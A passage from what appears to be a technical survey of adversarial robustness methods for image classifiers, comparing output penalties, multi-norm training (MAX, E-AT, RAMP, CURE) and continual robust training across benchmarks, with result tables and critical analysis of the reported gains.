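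The augmentations account for another part of the difference. The unpenalised network was trained with ordinary crops and flips, while the penalised one used AutoAugment, which changes images in much more varied ways. PGD accuracy against the source attack was 44.86% with crops and flips, 55.18% with AutoAugment, and 56.38% with AutoAugment and the penalty. About 90% of that gain therefore came from better augmentation. The unseen-attack results do not separate the effect of the penalty from that of augmentation, so the penalty's own contribution to transfer could be small.

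The penalty has a clearer effect on common corruptions, such as blur and artificial snow, which are not optimised to fool the network. AutoAugment lowered the average error on these from 24.03% to 23.38%, and adding the penalty lowered it further to 22.06%.

PGD may also overstate the penalised networks' robustness. The full method gained 11.5 points against the source attack when measured with PGD but only 8.1 with AutoAttack, and all the unseen-attack results use PGD. Baselines also vary between runs. Two unpenalised CIFAR-100 networks in the paper differ by 0.2 points in clean accuracy but by 5.8 points under the larger ℓ1 attack, a gap about as large as the penalty's gain over the better of the two.

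### Where penalised networks rank in benchmarks

In *MultiRobustBench* (Dai et al., 2023), average robustness separates the 16 defences better than worst-case robustness, because the worst-case scores are all tiny. Both scores express a defence's accuracy on each attack as a percentage of the accuracy achieved by training directly on that attack. The average score is the mean of these percentages, and the worst-case score is the lowest.

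The top network scored 67.76. It was trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, with extra data and a penalty on differences between its predictions for clean, attacked and noisy images. TRADES with an ℓ2 source and a million synthetic images came second, with 65.44. Jin and Rinard's network and the network that combines VR with perceptual adversarial training (PAT) came fourth and fifth, but the paper does not give their order. PAT alone came sixth. The two networks that combine VR with an ordinary ℓ2 or ℓ∞ source ranked eighth or lower.

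Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, who helped create the benchmark, also proposed VR, and the benchmark includes several attacks from their earlier VR experiments. This overlap matters little for the average ranking, which VR did not win, but more for the worst-case ranking, where VR with PAT came first, PAT second and Jin and Rinard's network third. The same three networks led in reverse order when Dai and colleagues changed the formula to divide each defence's lowest accuracy by the lowest reference accuracy.

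VR also does well on the benchmark's stability constant, which measures how sharply accuracy changes between attacks of similar difficulty. Take an attack P₁ that the network trained on and any other attack P₂. If s is the error of a ResNet-18 trained on the attack in question, the constant is

$$\max_{P_1,P_2}\frac{|\mathrm{acc}(P_1)-\mathrm{acc}(P_2)|}{|s(P_1)-s(P_2)|}$$

over pairs whose difficulties differ by at most 3 percentage points. Lower is better. VR's constant was 22% lower than plain adversarial training's with an ℓ∞ source, 18% lower with an ℓ2 source, and 15% lower than PAT's with a perceptual source.

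However, these constants are hard to trust. VR's value for the ℓ∞ source is 1,801. Accuracy cannot change by more than 100 points, so if both quantities are in percentage points, the two attacks that produce this value differ in difficulty by less than 0.06 points. Retraining the reference networks could change such a small difference severalfold, and the constant would change with it. Comparing defences is still informative if the same pair of attacks gives the maximum for each, because the denominator then cancels.

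*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested far more models, 706 robust networks in all, under 23 changes in the data and 6 changes in the attack. Robustness fell severely under these changes, but for many of them, a network's robustness after the change rose roughly in line with its ordinary robustness on the original data. If that pattern held for every attack, improving robustness to the known attack would be the best way to resist new ones. The noise penalties don't fit the pattern, since they lower source accuracy while raising accuracy under StAdv.

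### Training norm, architecture and data

ImageNet-UA began in 2019 with six unseen attacks. The 2023 version scores a network by its average accuracy over eight attacks, each at a medium strength that still lets people recognise the image. Researchers may not train on those eight, but they can use eleven others to tune settings such as λ. The main results cover ten models, none trained with VR, but they show how much choices other than VR affect the score.

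| Model | Adversarial training | Clean | Average of eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 76.1 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-50 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 54.5 | 10.0 |
| ResNet-50 | ℓ2, 5 | 56.1 | 13.9 |
| ConvNeXt-base | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 76.1 | 22.3 |
| ViT-base | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 76.8 | 25.8 |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | None | 86.1 | 27.7 |

Switching the source norm from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 raised the ResNet-50's score by 3.9 points and its clean accuracy by 1.6. Kang and colleagues had found the same in 2019. On 100 ImageNet classes, an ℓ2-trained network with 82.3% clean accuracy scored 46.8 on their original measure, compared with 42.2 for an ℓ∞-trained network with 79.8%. A penalty, by contrast, usually raises robustness to unseen attacks but lowers clean accuracy.

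Newer architectures and training recipes made a larger difference. The adversarially trained vision transformer (ViT-base) scored 15.8 points higher than the ResNet-50 trained on ℓ∞ attacks. The two models were trained with different radii, and a smaller radius can itself help against unseen attacks, so architecture does not explain the whole gap.

The best model, DINOv2, is a large vision transformer pre-trained on a huge collection of unlabelled images, with no adversarial training. It scored higher than the adversarially trained ViT-base under Kaleidoscope (46.2% versus 8.1%) but much lower under JPEG (14.3% versus 52.6%). Pre-training and adversarial training seem to protect against different attacks, so combining them might work better than either alone.

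Using a larger network does not reliably help on its own. Dai and colleagues (2023) trained four sizes of ResNet on CIFAR-10, and the two smaller ones generally had higher average scores than the two larger ones, whether the training attacks were ℓ2, ℓ∞ or perceptual. They suggest that larger networks overfit to the training attacks.

Adding a million synthetic training images raised the average score for all three sources. With perceptual training, the extra images improved worst-case scores against the norm-ball, JPEG and perceptual attacks but significantly lowered them against StAdv and Recolor. The penalties have almost the opposite effect, so it would make sense to test them together with extra data.

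Training for longer raised the average score, but with the norm-ball sources the worst-case score fell early in training and did not recover. Comparing penalties at different epochs could therefore change which one looks best.

### Changing only the radius

The mildest way to change an attack is to keep the norm and change the radius. Hou and Liu (2026) tested three penalty-based methods this way in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, using CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18. The methods were TRADES; MART, which gives more weight to differences between clean and attacked predictions when the network's confidence on the clean image is low; and NuAT, which penalises a matrix norm of the output differences across a whole batch. The columns give accuracy under 20-step ℓ∞ attacks of each radius.

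| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, 4/255 | 88.51 | 83.92 | 78.61 | 65.51 | 36.57 | 70.62 |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 84.07 | 80.27 | 75.82 | 65.71 | 43.10 | 69.79 |
| Adversarial, random radius | 87.59 | 83.78 | 78.58 | 67.01 | 39.21 | 71.23 |
| TRADES, λ = 2 | 81.92 | 78.00 | 73.51 | 62.89 | 41.50 | 67.56 |
| MART, λ = 5 | 80.92 | 77.36 | 73.46 | 64.57 | 44.85 | 68.23 |
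| NuAT | 80.23 | 77.61 | 75.10 | 69.13 | 46.18 | 69.65 |

None of the penalties gave a higher average than plain adversarial training at 8/255. MART and NuAT did better at the largest radius but lost more accuracy on clean images and the smallest perturbations. Drawing the training radius at random and plain adversarial training at 4/255 both gave a higher average than any penalty.

This tests performance on weaker attacks, since no test radius exceeds 8/255. Results can differ for stronger attacks. In Tack and colleagues' experiments, networks trained at 8/255 and tested at 16/255 scored 19.23% with plain adversarial training, 24.17% with TRADES and 23.36% with MART. A penalty that lowers accuracy at small radii may still be worthwhile against attacks larger than those in training.

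Hou and Liu propose a network that takes the expected radius as an extra input and rescales its features to match. It averaged 74.66% when given the correct radius and 73.14% when the input was always 8/255, ahead of every method in the table. They also tested the design on BERT, a language model, which classified news articles while the TextFooler attack replaced words with similar ones. It averaged 50.8% over six attack strengths, slightly below the 51.3% of ordinary adversarial training at the highest strength. The language experiment varied only the strength of one attack and included no output penalty, so it does not show whether VR or ALR would help a language model against new kinds of attack.

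## Penalties for training on several norm balls at once

A defender who knows several attacks in advance can train on all of them and add a penalty that keeps the network's outputs similar across attacks from different norms. In ordinary adversarial training, these penalties improve robustness to the training norms only a little over the best unpenalised methods. They help somewhat more in training for guaranteed robustness. Robustness to attacks outside those norms also improves, but mostly because of training on more than one norm.

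### The worst attack or the average one

Tramèr and Boneh proposed two objectives for k known perturbation sets S₁ to S_k:

$$\text{MAX:}\quad \min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\,\max_{i}\,\max_{x'\in S_i(x)}L(f(x'),y)$$

$$\text{AVG:}\quad \min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\,\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max_{x'\in S_i(x)}L(f(x'),y)$$

Suppose three attacks on the same image reach losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0. MAX updates the network only on the third attack. AVG gives each attack a third of the weight, including the two the network already resists.

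MAX and AVG both run every attack on every image. With three ten-step attacks, MAX needs 31 passes through the network per image and AVG needs 33, compared with 11 for training on one attack. In *RAMP*, Jiang and Singh (2024) measured 219 seconds per epoch for MAX and 78 for single-attack training on a ResNet-18, a ratio of 2.8, which matches the ratio of passes.

Drawing one attack at random for each update avoids the extra computation. Croce and Hein's E-AT draws only from ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks. MSD, by Maini and colleagues, picks the norm that gives the highest loss at each step of the attack. The table gives AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 at the usual radii, averaged over five runs. Jiang and Singh took all the figures except their own from Croce and Hein.

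| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVG | 84.6 | 40.8 | 68.4 | 52.1 | 40.1 |
| Random, three norms | 83.9 | 40.7 | 68.0 | 54.0 | 40.4 |
| E-AT | 82.2 | 42.7 | 67.5 | 53.6 | 42.4 |
| MSD | 81.1 | 44.9 | 65.9 | 49.5 | 43.9 |
| MAX | 80.4 | 45.7 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 44.0 |
| RAMP, λ = 2 | 82.1 | 45.5 | 66.6 | 48.4 | 44.0 |
| RAMP, λ = 5 | 81.2 | 46.0 | 65.8 | 48.3 | 44.6 |

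MAX has about four points more union accuracy than AVG and about four points less clean accuracy.

### How two norms can cover a third

E-AT never trains on ℓ2 attacks, yet its ℓ2 accuracy is higher than that of MAX, which does. The convex-hull argument of Croce and Hein explains how this can happen. Take a linear classifier with weights w, and let m be its score for the correct class at x, with the decision boundary at zero. The smallest ℓp change that reaches the boundary has size m/‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Resisting an ℓ1 ball of radius ε₁ therefore requires ‖w‖_∞ ≤ m/ε₁, and resisting an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε_∞ requires ‖w‖₁ ≤ m/ε_∞. Together these limit the ℓ2 norm of the weights:

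$$\|w\|_2^2\;\le\;\|w\|_\infty\,\|w\|_1\;\le\;\frac{m^2}{\varepsilon_1\,\varepsilon_\infty}$$

The classifier must then resist every ℓ2 change smaller than √(ε₁ε_∞), which is 0.61 for the usual radii, as given earlier. The same steps give a radius of ε₁^(1/p) · ε_∞^(1−1/p) for any ℓp norm.

Deep networks seem to roughly follow this pattern. E-AT's accuracy fell from 67.5% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 to 47.3% at 1 and 25.5% at 1.5. At 1.5, well beyond 0.61, MAX reached 35.7%, so training on ℓ2 attacks had become worthwhile.

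Adding a second norm also improves ℓ2 robustness more than adding variation regularisation (VR) to ℓ∞ training. In the experiments of Dai and colleagues, about 25% of images survived both the ℓ∞ source attack and an ℓ2 attack of radius 1, whatever the strength of VR. E-AT's union accuracy over the same two attacks and an ℓ1 attack was 40.3%, so at least that share of images survived the first two. Its clean accuracy was 83.4%, about the same as the ℓ∞ network's without VR. The two papers use slightly different versions of ResNet-18, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 15 points.

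VR with an ℓ2 source compares no better with E-AT on norm balls. Only 13.4% of images survived both the source attack and an ℓ∞ attack of radius 12/255, while E-AT's union accuracy at that radius was 28.7%. However, E-AT had trained on ℓ∞, and it had lower clean accuracy (77.5%, against 85.2% for VR). Full VR on one norm takes 33 passes per image, slightly more than MAX on three, so training on the norms directly is usually better when they are known in advance. This comparison does not cover VR's large gains under StAdv, an attack that Jiang and Singh did not test.

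### A regulariser for every ℓp norm at once

Croce and Hein turned the linear argument into a training penalty with a guarantee. Flat walls, where units switch on or off, bound the region around each image in which a ReLU network is linear. The decision boundary inside the region is flat too. Let d₁(h) and d_∞(h) be the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ distances from the image to a wall or decision boundary h. Apart from averaging weights, the penalty is

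$$\sum_{h}\Big[\max\Big(0,\,1-\frac{d_1(h)}{\gamma_1}\Big)+\max\Big(0,\,1-\frac{d_\infty(h)}{\gamma_\infty}\Big)\Big]$$

where the sum covers the nearest walls and the decision boundaries. It falls to zero once they are all at least γ₁ away in ℓ1 distance and γ_∞ away in ℓ∞ distance.

A perturbed image cannot change class without crossing one of these surfaces. If the smallest ℓ1 and ℓ∞ distances to them are ε₁ and ε_∞, the formula above gives a safe radius for every p ≥ 1, so robustness provably transfers to norms not used in training. However, the guarantee holds only within the linear region, and these regions tend to be small in networks with many units. It is also not useful against StAdv or Recolor, whose changes are usually much larger than these radii.

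Jin and Rinard's Hamming term pursues a related aim but gives no certificate.

### How RAMP works

RAMP adds a pairing penalty to a version of MAX that uses only two norms. Unlike adversarial logit pairing, it compares two attacked images.

1. Choose the two norms, q and r, whose robustness conflicts most. At the usual CIFAR-10 radii, Jiang and Singh choose ℓ∞ and ℓ1.
2. Attack each image separately within the two balls, giving x_q and x_r.
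3. Keep the images whose x_q the network classifies correctly. Call this set C.
4. Penalise the KL divergence between the two predictions on C, and add the higher of the two classification losses on all n images in the batch.

The loss for the batch is

$$\frac1n\sum_{x}\max_{p\in\{q,r\}}L(f(x_p),y)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{|C|}\sum_{x\in C}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x_q)\,\|\,p(x_r)\big)$$

Restricting the penalty to C keeps the network from learning to copy a wrong prediction from one attack to the other. The penalty is meant to preserve robustness to q while the network learns to resist r. Jiang and Singh saw the need for this when an ℓ∞-robust network lost much of its ℓ∞ robustness after a single epoch of training on ℓ1 attacks.

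Their rule for choosing the norms is questionable. They say they select the two balls with the largest volumes, but in 3,072 dimensions the ℓ1 ball is the smallest of the three. Cubes with the same volumes as the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 balls would have sides of about 0.063, 0.037 and 0.021, so the rule would select ℓ∞ and ℓ2. The convex-hull argument better supports their choice of ℓ1 and ℓ∞, since robustness to both can cover an ℓ2 radius of 0.5.

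When training from scratch, RAMP also uses gradient projection, which is a change to the weight update and not a penalty. Each epoch trains one copy of the network on clean images and another on attacked images, both from the same starting weights. For each layer, let g_n and g_a be the resulting changes in the weights. If the cosine of the angle between them is positive, RAMP multiplies g_n by that cosine to get g_p. Otherwise g_p is zero. The layer's weights then change by

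$$\beta\,g_p+(1-\beta)\,g_a,\qquad \beta=0.5$$

The clean update therefore contributes only where it points in broadly the same direction as the adversarial one. On a network trained only on ℓ∞ attacks, projection raised AutoAttack accuracy from 47.4% to 48.3% and clean accuracy from 84.2% to 84.5%. Jiang and Singh offer a theorem to explain the gain, but it applies to a slightly different update, in which g_p is the projection of g_a onto the direction of g_n.

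### What RAMP gains on the norms it knows

At λ = 5, RAMP's union accuracy is 0.6 points higher than MAX's, which is about the size of the variation between runs. At λ = 2, the two tie on union accuracy, and RAMP's clean accuracy is 1.7 points higher. RAMP also trains faster, taking 157 seconds per epoch compared with 219 for MAX.

The pairing penalty seems to contribute little. When RAMP starts from an ℓ∞-robust network, it leaves out gradient projection, so it differs from MAX mainly in the pairing penalty and in using two attacks instead of three. In this setting, its union accuracy was 0.1 to 0.7 points higher than MAX's across three sets of radii. When RAMP trained from scratch with projection, the gains were 0.0, 1.5 and 2.7 points.

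The choice of distance also matters little. With λ = 1.5, union accuracy was 43.1% with KL divergence, 43.5% with squared distance and 42.9% with cosine distance. Clean accuracy was highest with cosine distance and lowest with squared distance.

Jiang and Singh report larger gains on bigger models. On ImageNet, a vision transformer reached 29.1% union accuracy with RAMP, compared with 23.4% with E-AT, but its clean accuracy was lower, at 66.0% compared with 68.4%. On CIFAR-10, union accuracy for a WideResNet-70-16 rose from 51.6% to 53.3%. E-AT is the only baseline in these comparisons, so the gains include the benefit of training on the worse of two attacks, as RAMP does, instead of a random one, as E-AT does.

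### RAMP on attacks outside its training

Jiang and Singh tested WideResNet-28-10 networks on six further attacks. Five of them (Fog, Snow, Gabor, Elastic and JPEG) appear in earlier benchmarks, and the sixth is an ℓ0 attack that changes up to nine pixels by any amount. They also reported accuracy on common corruptions.

| Training | Corruptions | Average of six attacks | Union of six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
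| ℓ1 only | 78.2 | 46.9 | 12.8 |
| ℓ2 only | 77.2 | 47.5 | 16.2 |
| ℓ∞ only | 73.4 | 46.2 | 19.1 |
| E-AT | 71.5 | 49.4 | 21.9 |
| MAX | 71.0 | 49.6 | 24.4 |
| RAMP | 75.5 | 50.9 | 26.1 |

RAMP's union accuracy is 7.0 points higher than that of the best single-norm network. MAX, which has no penalty, is 5.3 points higher than the same network. Jiang and Singh call the combined result "universal robustness", but networks trained on ℓ1 or ℓ2 alone do better on common corruptions.

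On a ResNet-18, RAMP's lead over MAX is larger, with a union accuracy of 25.9% against 20.6%. But their average accuracies are almost equal, because RAMP scores 14 points lower on the ℓ0 attack, which offsets its gains on Snow, Gabor and Elastic. Some of RAMP's transfer may again come from gradient projection, since these tests do not separate its effect from that of pairing.

### Reducing correlations between weights

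Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, improved RAMP slightly with a penalty that does not compare outputs at all. Their theory treats the weights as random variables and gives a tighter bound on robust error when the weights are less correlated. Estimating those correlations directly is too expensive, so they use the activations a that enter the last layer. Let P be the inverse of the average of aaᵀ over a batch. They rescale P so that its diagonal entries equal 1 and penalise the sum of its squared entries:

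$$A_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}}{\sqrt{P_{ii}P_{jj}}},\qquad r_{\text{weights}}=\|A_{\text{clean}}\|_F^2+\|A_{\text{adv}}\|_F^2$$

The diagonal cannot change, so the penalty pushes the other entries towards zero. The penalty adds about 20% to the time per epoch in single-attack training.

The penalty raised RAMP's union accuracy from 59.1% to 59.9% at radii of 2/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. With an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and an ℓ2 radius of 1.5, union accuracy rose from 37.1% to 37.5%. Clean accuracy also rose, by 0.8 and 0.5 points. Jin and colleagues took the RAMP baselines from Jiang and Singh's paper, and gains this small could partly reflect differences between training runs. All the multi-norm tests used trained norms or norm balls of the same kinds, so they give no evidence of transfer to attacks like StAdv.

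### Adding generated noise to the comparison

Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2021), in *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness*, compare three versions of each image: the clean image, an attacked one and one with generated noise. Each update draws the attack from a random norm, which keeps the attack cost close to that of ordinary adversarial training. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the network's predictions for the three versions, the consistency term is

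$$r_{\text{cons}}(x)=\frac13\sum_{i=1}^{3}\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,\bar p),\qquad \bar p=\frac{p_1+p_2+p_3}{3}$$

This penalty is zero only when all three predictions agree. Unlike RAMP's penalty, it includes the clean image, so it also penalises predictions that differ from the clean one.

A second, smaller network generates the noise. Training gives the classifier a few trial updates on noisy images, measures its loss on attacked images, and adjusts the generator to reduce that loss. The generator therefore learns to produce noise that makes the classifier more robust, which may not be the noise that fools it most.

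The top network in *MultiRobustBench*'s average ranking used a penalty of this kind, along with extra training data.

### Certified training on two norms

Certified accuracy is the share of images for which a verifier proves that no perturbation in the set changes the answer. It is a lower bound on robustness, whereas accuracy measured by attacks is an upper bound. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024) proposes CURE, which trains for certified robustness to ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations together.

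CURE builds on interval bound propagation, which takes a box of possible inputs and computes, layer by layer, the range of values each unit could take. The network is provably correct on the whole box if the lowest possible score for the right class exceeds the highest possible score for every other class. The ranges are very loose for a large box, so CURE trains on a small box around an adversarial example. A separate verifier then checks the finished network.

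The alignment term resembles RAMP's pairing penalty but compares bounds instead of predictions. For each norm, it subtracts the lowest possible score of the correct class from the highest possible score of every class. A softmax turns these differences into a distribution, and the term penalises the KL divergence between the distributions for the two norms. It applies only to images that the bounds already certify for one of the two norms.

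Jiang and colleagues motivate this by noting that the union error equals the error under one norm plus the share of images classified correctly under that norm but not the other. If two attacks each leave 60% of images correctly classified, union accuracy can be anywhere from 20% to 60%, depending on how much the misclassified images overlap.

The table gives certified accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with radii of 8/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 1 for ℓ1. No method trains on ℓ1.

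| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 51.8 | 36.3 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| ℓ2 only | 78.6 | 0.0 | 56.5 | 75.8 | 0.0 |
| Sum of both losses | 51.3 | 23.9 | 34.0 | 38.6 | 21.4 |
| One norm for each half of the batch | 53.0 | 28.9 | 28.0 | 34.6 | 24.0 |
| Higher of the two losses | 51.5 | 33.9 | 19.5 | 21.6 | 16.8 |
| Higher loss + alignment | 50.2 | 33.8 | 25.4 | 27.9 | 23.6 |
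| Higher loss + alignment + projection | 49.5 | 34.2 | 28.1 | 32.0 | 26.3 |
| Alignment, starting from the ℓ∞ network | 40.2 | 30.2 | 30.8 | 34.8 | 29.3 |

Adding alignment to training on the higher loss raises union accuracy by 6.8 points. Most of this gain comes from a 5.9-point rise in ℓ2 accuracy, so greater overlap between failures explains little of it. Without alignment, training on the higher loss is also the weakest of the three combinations, while giving each norm half of the batch reaches 24.0%.

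The benefit depends on the radii and the dataset. With an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 and smaller ℓ1 and ℓ2 balls, training on ℓ∞ alone gives 60.3% union accuracy, and the full method gives 61.2%. On MNIST at the larger radii, the full method reaches 70.5%, compared with 50.3% for the best unaligned combination. On TinyImageNet, splitting the batch does slightly better than the full method (23.5% against 22.4%), but that test covers only 170 images.

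Multi-norm training also transfers to geometric changes such as rotation and shearing, again without a clear advantage for alignment. On CIFAR-10, average certified accuracy was 28.1% with ℓ∞ training, 32.9% with the full method and 34.9% with the sum of both losses. Against 2×2-pixel patches, splitting the batch gave 16.0% and the full method gave 10.1%, while the single-norm networks scored zero. On MNIST, the full method did best on patches, at 77.4% compared with 72.8%.

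Jiang and colleagues also applied CURE to the language model BERT on the task of judging whether film reviews were positive, using norm balls around its internal representation of the text. Accuracy under PWWS, a word-replacement attack like TextFooler, was 16.8% after ℓ∞ training, 24.0% after training on the higher of the two losses, and 28.4% with the full method. Under TextFooler, it was 9.4%, 15.6% and 17.6%. These accuracies are measured and have no certificate, but they suggest that some of the transfer extends beyond images and that most of it again comes from the second norm.

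## Adding a new attack to a trained model

When someone discovers a new attack on a deployed classifier, its owner can either retrain from scratch on all the known attacks or update the existing network. Updating is faster, but it may make the network less robust to earlier attacks. Dai and colleagues (2025) propose continual robust training, which uses the ALR penalty to limit this drop in robustness. The penalty clearly helps on CIFAR-10 when the network was first trained on ℓ2 attacks. In other settings, the choice of first attack and the rule for choosing attacks during the update often matter more.

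### First training and fine-tuning

The network first trains for 100 epochs on one known attack, with ALR added to the loss. Whenever a new attack appears, the trainer fine-tunes the current network for ten epochs, at a learning rate of 0.001 instead of the initial 0.1. Dai and colleagues compare three rules for choosing the attack during fine-tuning:

- Use only the new attack.
- Use the worst of the known attacks on each image, as in the MAX objective.
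- Draw one known attack at random for each batch, favouring those with high error.

The third rule is the one Croce and Hein use in E-AT. If e_i is the network's recent average error under attack i, the probability of drawing that attack is

$$\frac{e_i}{\sum_j e_j}$$

An ℓ2-trained network without ALR misclassifies about 30% of images under ℓ2 and 98% under StAdv. If fine-tuning started with these error rates, 76% of the first batches would use StAdv. With ALR in the initial training, the StAdv error is 52%, which would reduce that share to 63%.

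During fine-tuning, ALR applies to whichever attack the batch uses. It therefore covers only the newest attack under the first rule, but under the third it also covers older attacks when a batch uses them. Dai and colleagues do not report results for ALR with the worst-attack rule.

With four known attacks, the worst-attack rule needs 41 passes through the network per image. Sampling needs 11, or 14 with one-step ALR. The last update took 8.45 hours with the worst-attack rule, 2.34 hours with sampling, and 3.35 hours with sampling and one-step ALR.

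### The CIFAR-10 sequence

Dai and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 on ℓ2 attacks, then introduced StAdv, ℓ∞ and Recolor in that order. The rows with ALR use it in both initial training (λ = 1) and fine-tuning (λ = 0.5). The first three columns give union accuracy over the attacks known at that point, and the next two describe the final network.

| Training | Union after StAdv | Union after ℓ∞ | Union after Recolor | Average | Clean | Total hours |
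|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New attack only | 41.05 | 7.95 | 2.49 | 42.26 | 90.41 | 16.14 |
| New attack only + ALR | 55.04 | 36.66 | 19.20 | 46.01 | 90.45 | 27.91 |
| Sampled attack | 48.13 | 28.96 | 29.44 | 54.41 | 86.64 | 15.69 |
| Sampled attack + ALR | 55.83 | 35.68 | 34.92 | 58.85 | 87.62 | 26.86 |
| Worst attack | 51.32 | 35.18 | 36.02 | 57.71 | 83.64 | 26.75 |
| From scratch, random attack | – | – | 30.76 | 54.27 | 86.32 | 13.15 |
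| From scratch, worst attack | – | – | 37.44 | 54.18 | 84.30 | 61.09 |

Fine-tuning on StAdv alone lowered accuracy under ℓ2 by 24.25 points without ALR and 7.62 with it. Introducing ℓ∞ lowered accuracy under StAdv by 43.3 points without ALR and 14.2 with it.

In the last update, however, ALR made forgetting worse. Fine-tuning on Recolor alone lowered accuracy under ℓ2 by 7.6 points with ALR and 4.1 without it, and accuracy under ℓ∞ by 14.7 points with ALR and 12.0 without it. Accuracy under StAdv also fell further with ALR, although it was already low in the network trained without ALR and could not fall much more. ALR therefore does not replace replay, which is continued training on the older attacks. Replay is always possible here because the defender still knows how to generate those attacks.

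With sampled attacks, ALR raised the final union accuracy by 5.5 points and the average by 4.4. The resulting model had a higher average and a slightly lower union accuracy than one trained from scratch on the worst attack, and took less than half the time to train. But the worst-attack rule without a penalty gave about the same average and union accuracy in the same total time. The advantages of ALR with sampling are shorter updates and a clean accuracy four points higher.

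Short updates matter because the deployed network remains vulnerable until the update finishes. In their conference slides, Dai and colleagues describe each update as more than three times as fast as training from scratch. Even the fastest from-scratch method, which draws attacks at random, took 10.9 to 12.4 hours each time, compared with about three for an update.

Two variations gave slightly better final results. Fine-tuning for 25 epochs instead of ten raised union accuracy to 36.83%, but the last update took 7.78 hours. Penalising features instead of logits, with λ = 5, gave a union accuracy of 37.15% and a clean accuracy of 83.94% after ten epochs.

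### How much the first training contributes

Most of the final robustness was present before any fine-tuning. After training on ℓ2 attacks with ALR, the network had a union accuracy of 31.27% over all four attacks and an average accuracy of 54.38%. The three updates with sampled attacks and ALR raised union accuracy by 3.7 points and average accuracy by 4.5 points.

The first update, fine-tuning on ℓ2 and StAdv, raised accuracy under StAdv from 48.23% to 65.14% but lowered it under ℓ∞, which the defender did not yet know about, from 34.00% to 15.36%. Union accuracy over all four attacks fell to 15.29% and recovered only once ℓ∞ was added to the training. An update can therefore undo robustness that had carried over from the first training, and a defender who tests only known attacks would not notice.

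### Why an update can undo earlier robustness

*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* gives a condition under which fine-tuning on a new attack does not raise the average loss. Let R be the average of the robust losses for the old attack and the new one. Suppose fine-tuning moves the weights by Δθ in the direction that lowers the new attack's loss fastest. For a small move, Taylor's theorem gives approximately

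$$\Delta R\;\lesssim\;-\|\nabla R\|\,\|\Delta\theta\|\cos\psi+\tfrac12\,\lambda_{\max}\|\Delta\theta\|^2$$

Here ψ is the angle between the gradient of R and the gradient of the new attack's loss, and λ_max is the greatest curvature of R in any direction. The right-hand side is negative as long as

$$\|\Delta\theta\|<\frac{2\,\|\nabla R\|\cos\psi}{\lambda_{\max}}$$

If the two attacks need very different changes to the weights, cos ψ is small and so is the safe distance. Repeated steps on one attack can easily exceed that distance, while alternating between attacks helps keep the network within it. The condition applies only to the average loss, so the old attack's loss may still rise if the new attack's loss falls by more.

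Dai et al.'s transfer theorem bounds the difference between two attacks' losses on one network. It does not directly address forgetting, which is a change in one attack's loss between two networks. Dai and colleagues list the comparison between networks as a question for future theory.

### Tests on 144 pairs of attacks

Dai and colleagues trained ImageNette networks without a penalty and added one only during fine-tuning, to separate the effect of ALR in fine-tuning from its effect in initial training. They paired each of twelve initial attacks with each of twelve new ones, giving 144 pairs. When both attacks were of the same type, the new one was stronger. Every run used sampled attacks, and union accuracy covered the two attacks in the pair.

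ALR raised union accuracy for most pairs. The gain was 8.66 points for StAdv followed by Kaleidoscope and 7.85 points for ℓ2 followed by Snow. Clean accuracy usually fell. Accuracy under the first attack rose for some pairs and fell for others, and generally fell when the new attack was ℓ∞. Variation regularisation also helped, but less consistently.

Uniform and Gaussian noise penalties generally lowered union accuracy and accuracy under each of the two attacks. In initial training, noise had improved robustness to unseen attacks but somewhat reduced robustness to the attack used in training. In this test the network trains on both attacks, so noise still reduces robustness to them, and there is no unseen attack for it to help against.

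Dai and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, applying a penalty only during the first training. All four penalties improved union accuracy after fine-tuning for most pairs, and ALR and variation regularisation were again more consistent than noise. A trainer could therefore save some computation by using noise in the first training, but should switch to ALR for the updates.

### Other datasets and first attacks

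The benefit of ALR varies with the dataset and the order of the attacks. The table gives final union accuracy over the same four types of attack. The sequences that start with ℓ∞ continue with StAdv, Recolor and ℓ2.

| Dataset | First attack | Sampled | Sampled + ALR | Worst attack | From scratch, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 29.44 | 34.92 | 36.02 | 37.44 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 37.23 | 38.24 | 41.48 | 37.44 |
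| ImageNette | ℓ2 | 36.31 | 42.62 | 41.40 | 55.31 |
| ImageNette | ℓ∞ | 50.55 | 51.95 | 54.19 | 55.31 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2 | 10.57 | 8.11 | 14.55 | 18.74 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ | 15.83 | 15.96 | 18.61 | 19.15 |

Dai and colleagues describe the gains on ImageNette as generally much smaller than those on CIFAR-10. An exception is the 6.3-point gain at the end of the ℓ2 sequence, which shrank to 3.9 points with 25 epochs of fine-tuning. In those longer runs, ALR lowered union accuracy after each of the two earlier updates, by 1.2 and 3.0 points.

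On CIFAR-100, ALR generally did not help. In the sequence starting with ℓ2, it raised union accuracy by two to three points after the first two updates but lowered it by 2.5 points after the last one. Dai and colleagues suggest that resisting several attacks at once is hard on CIFAR-100.

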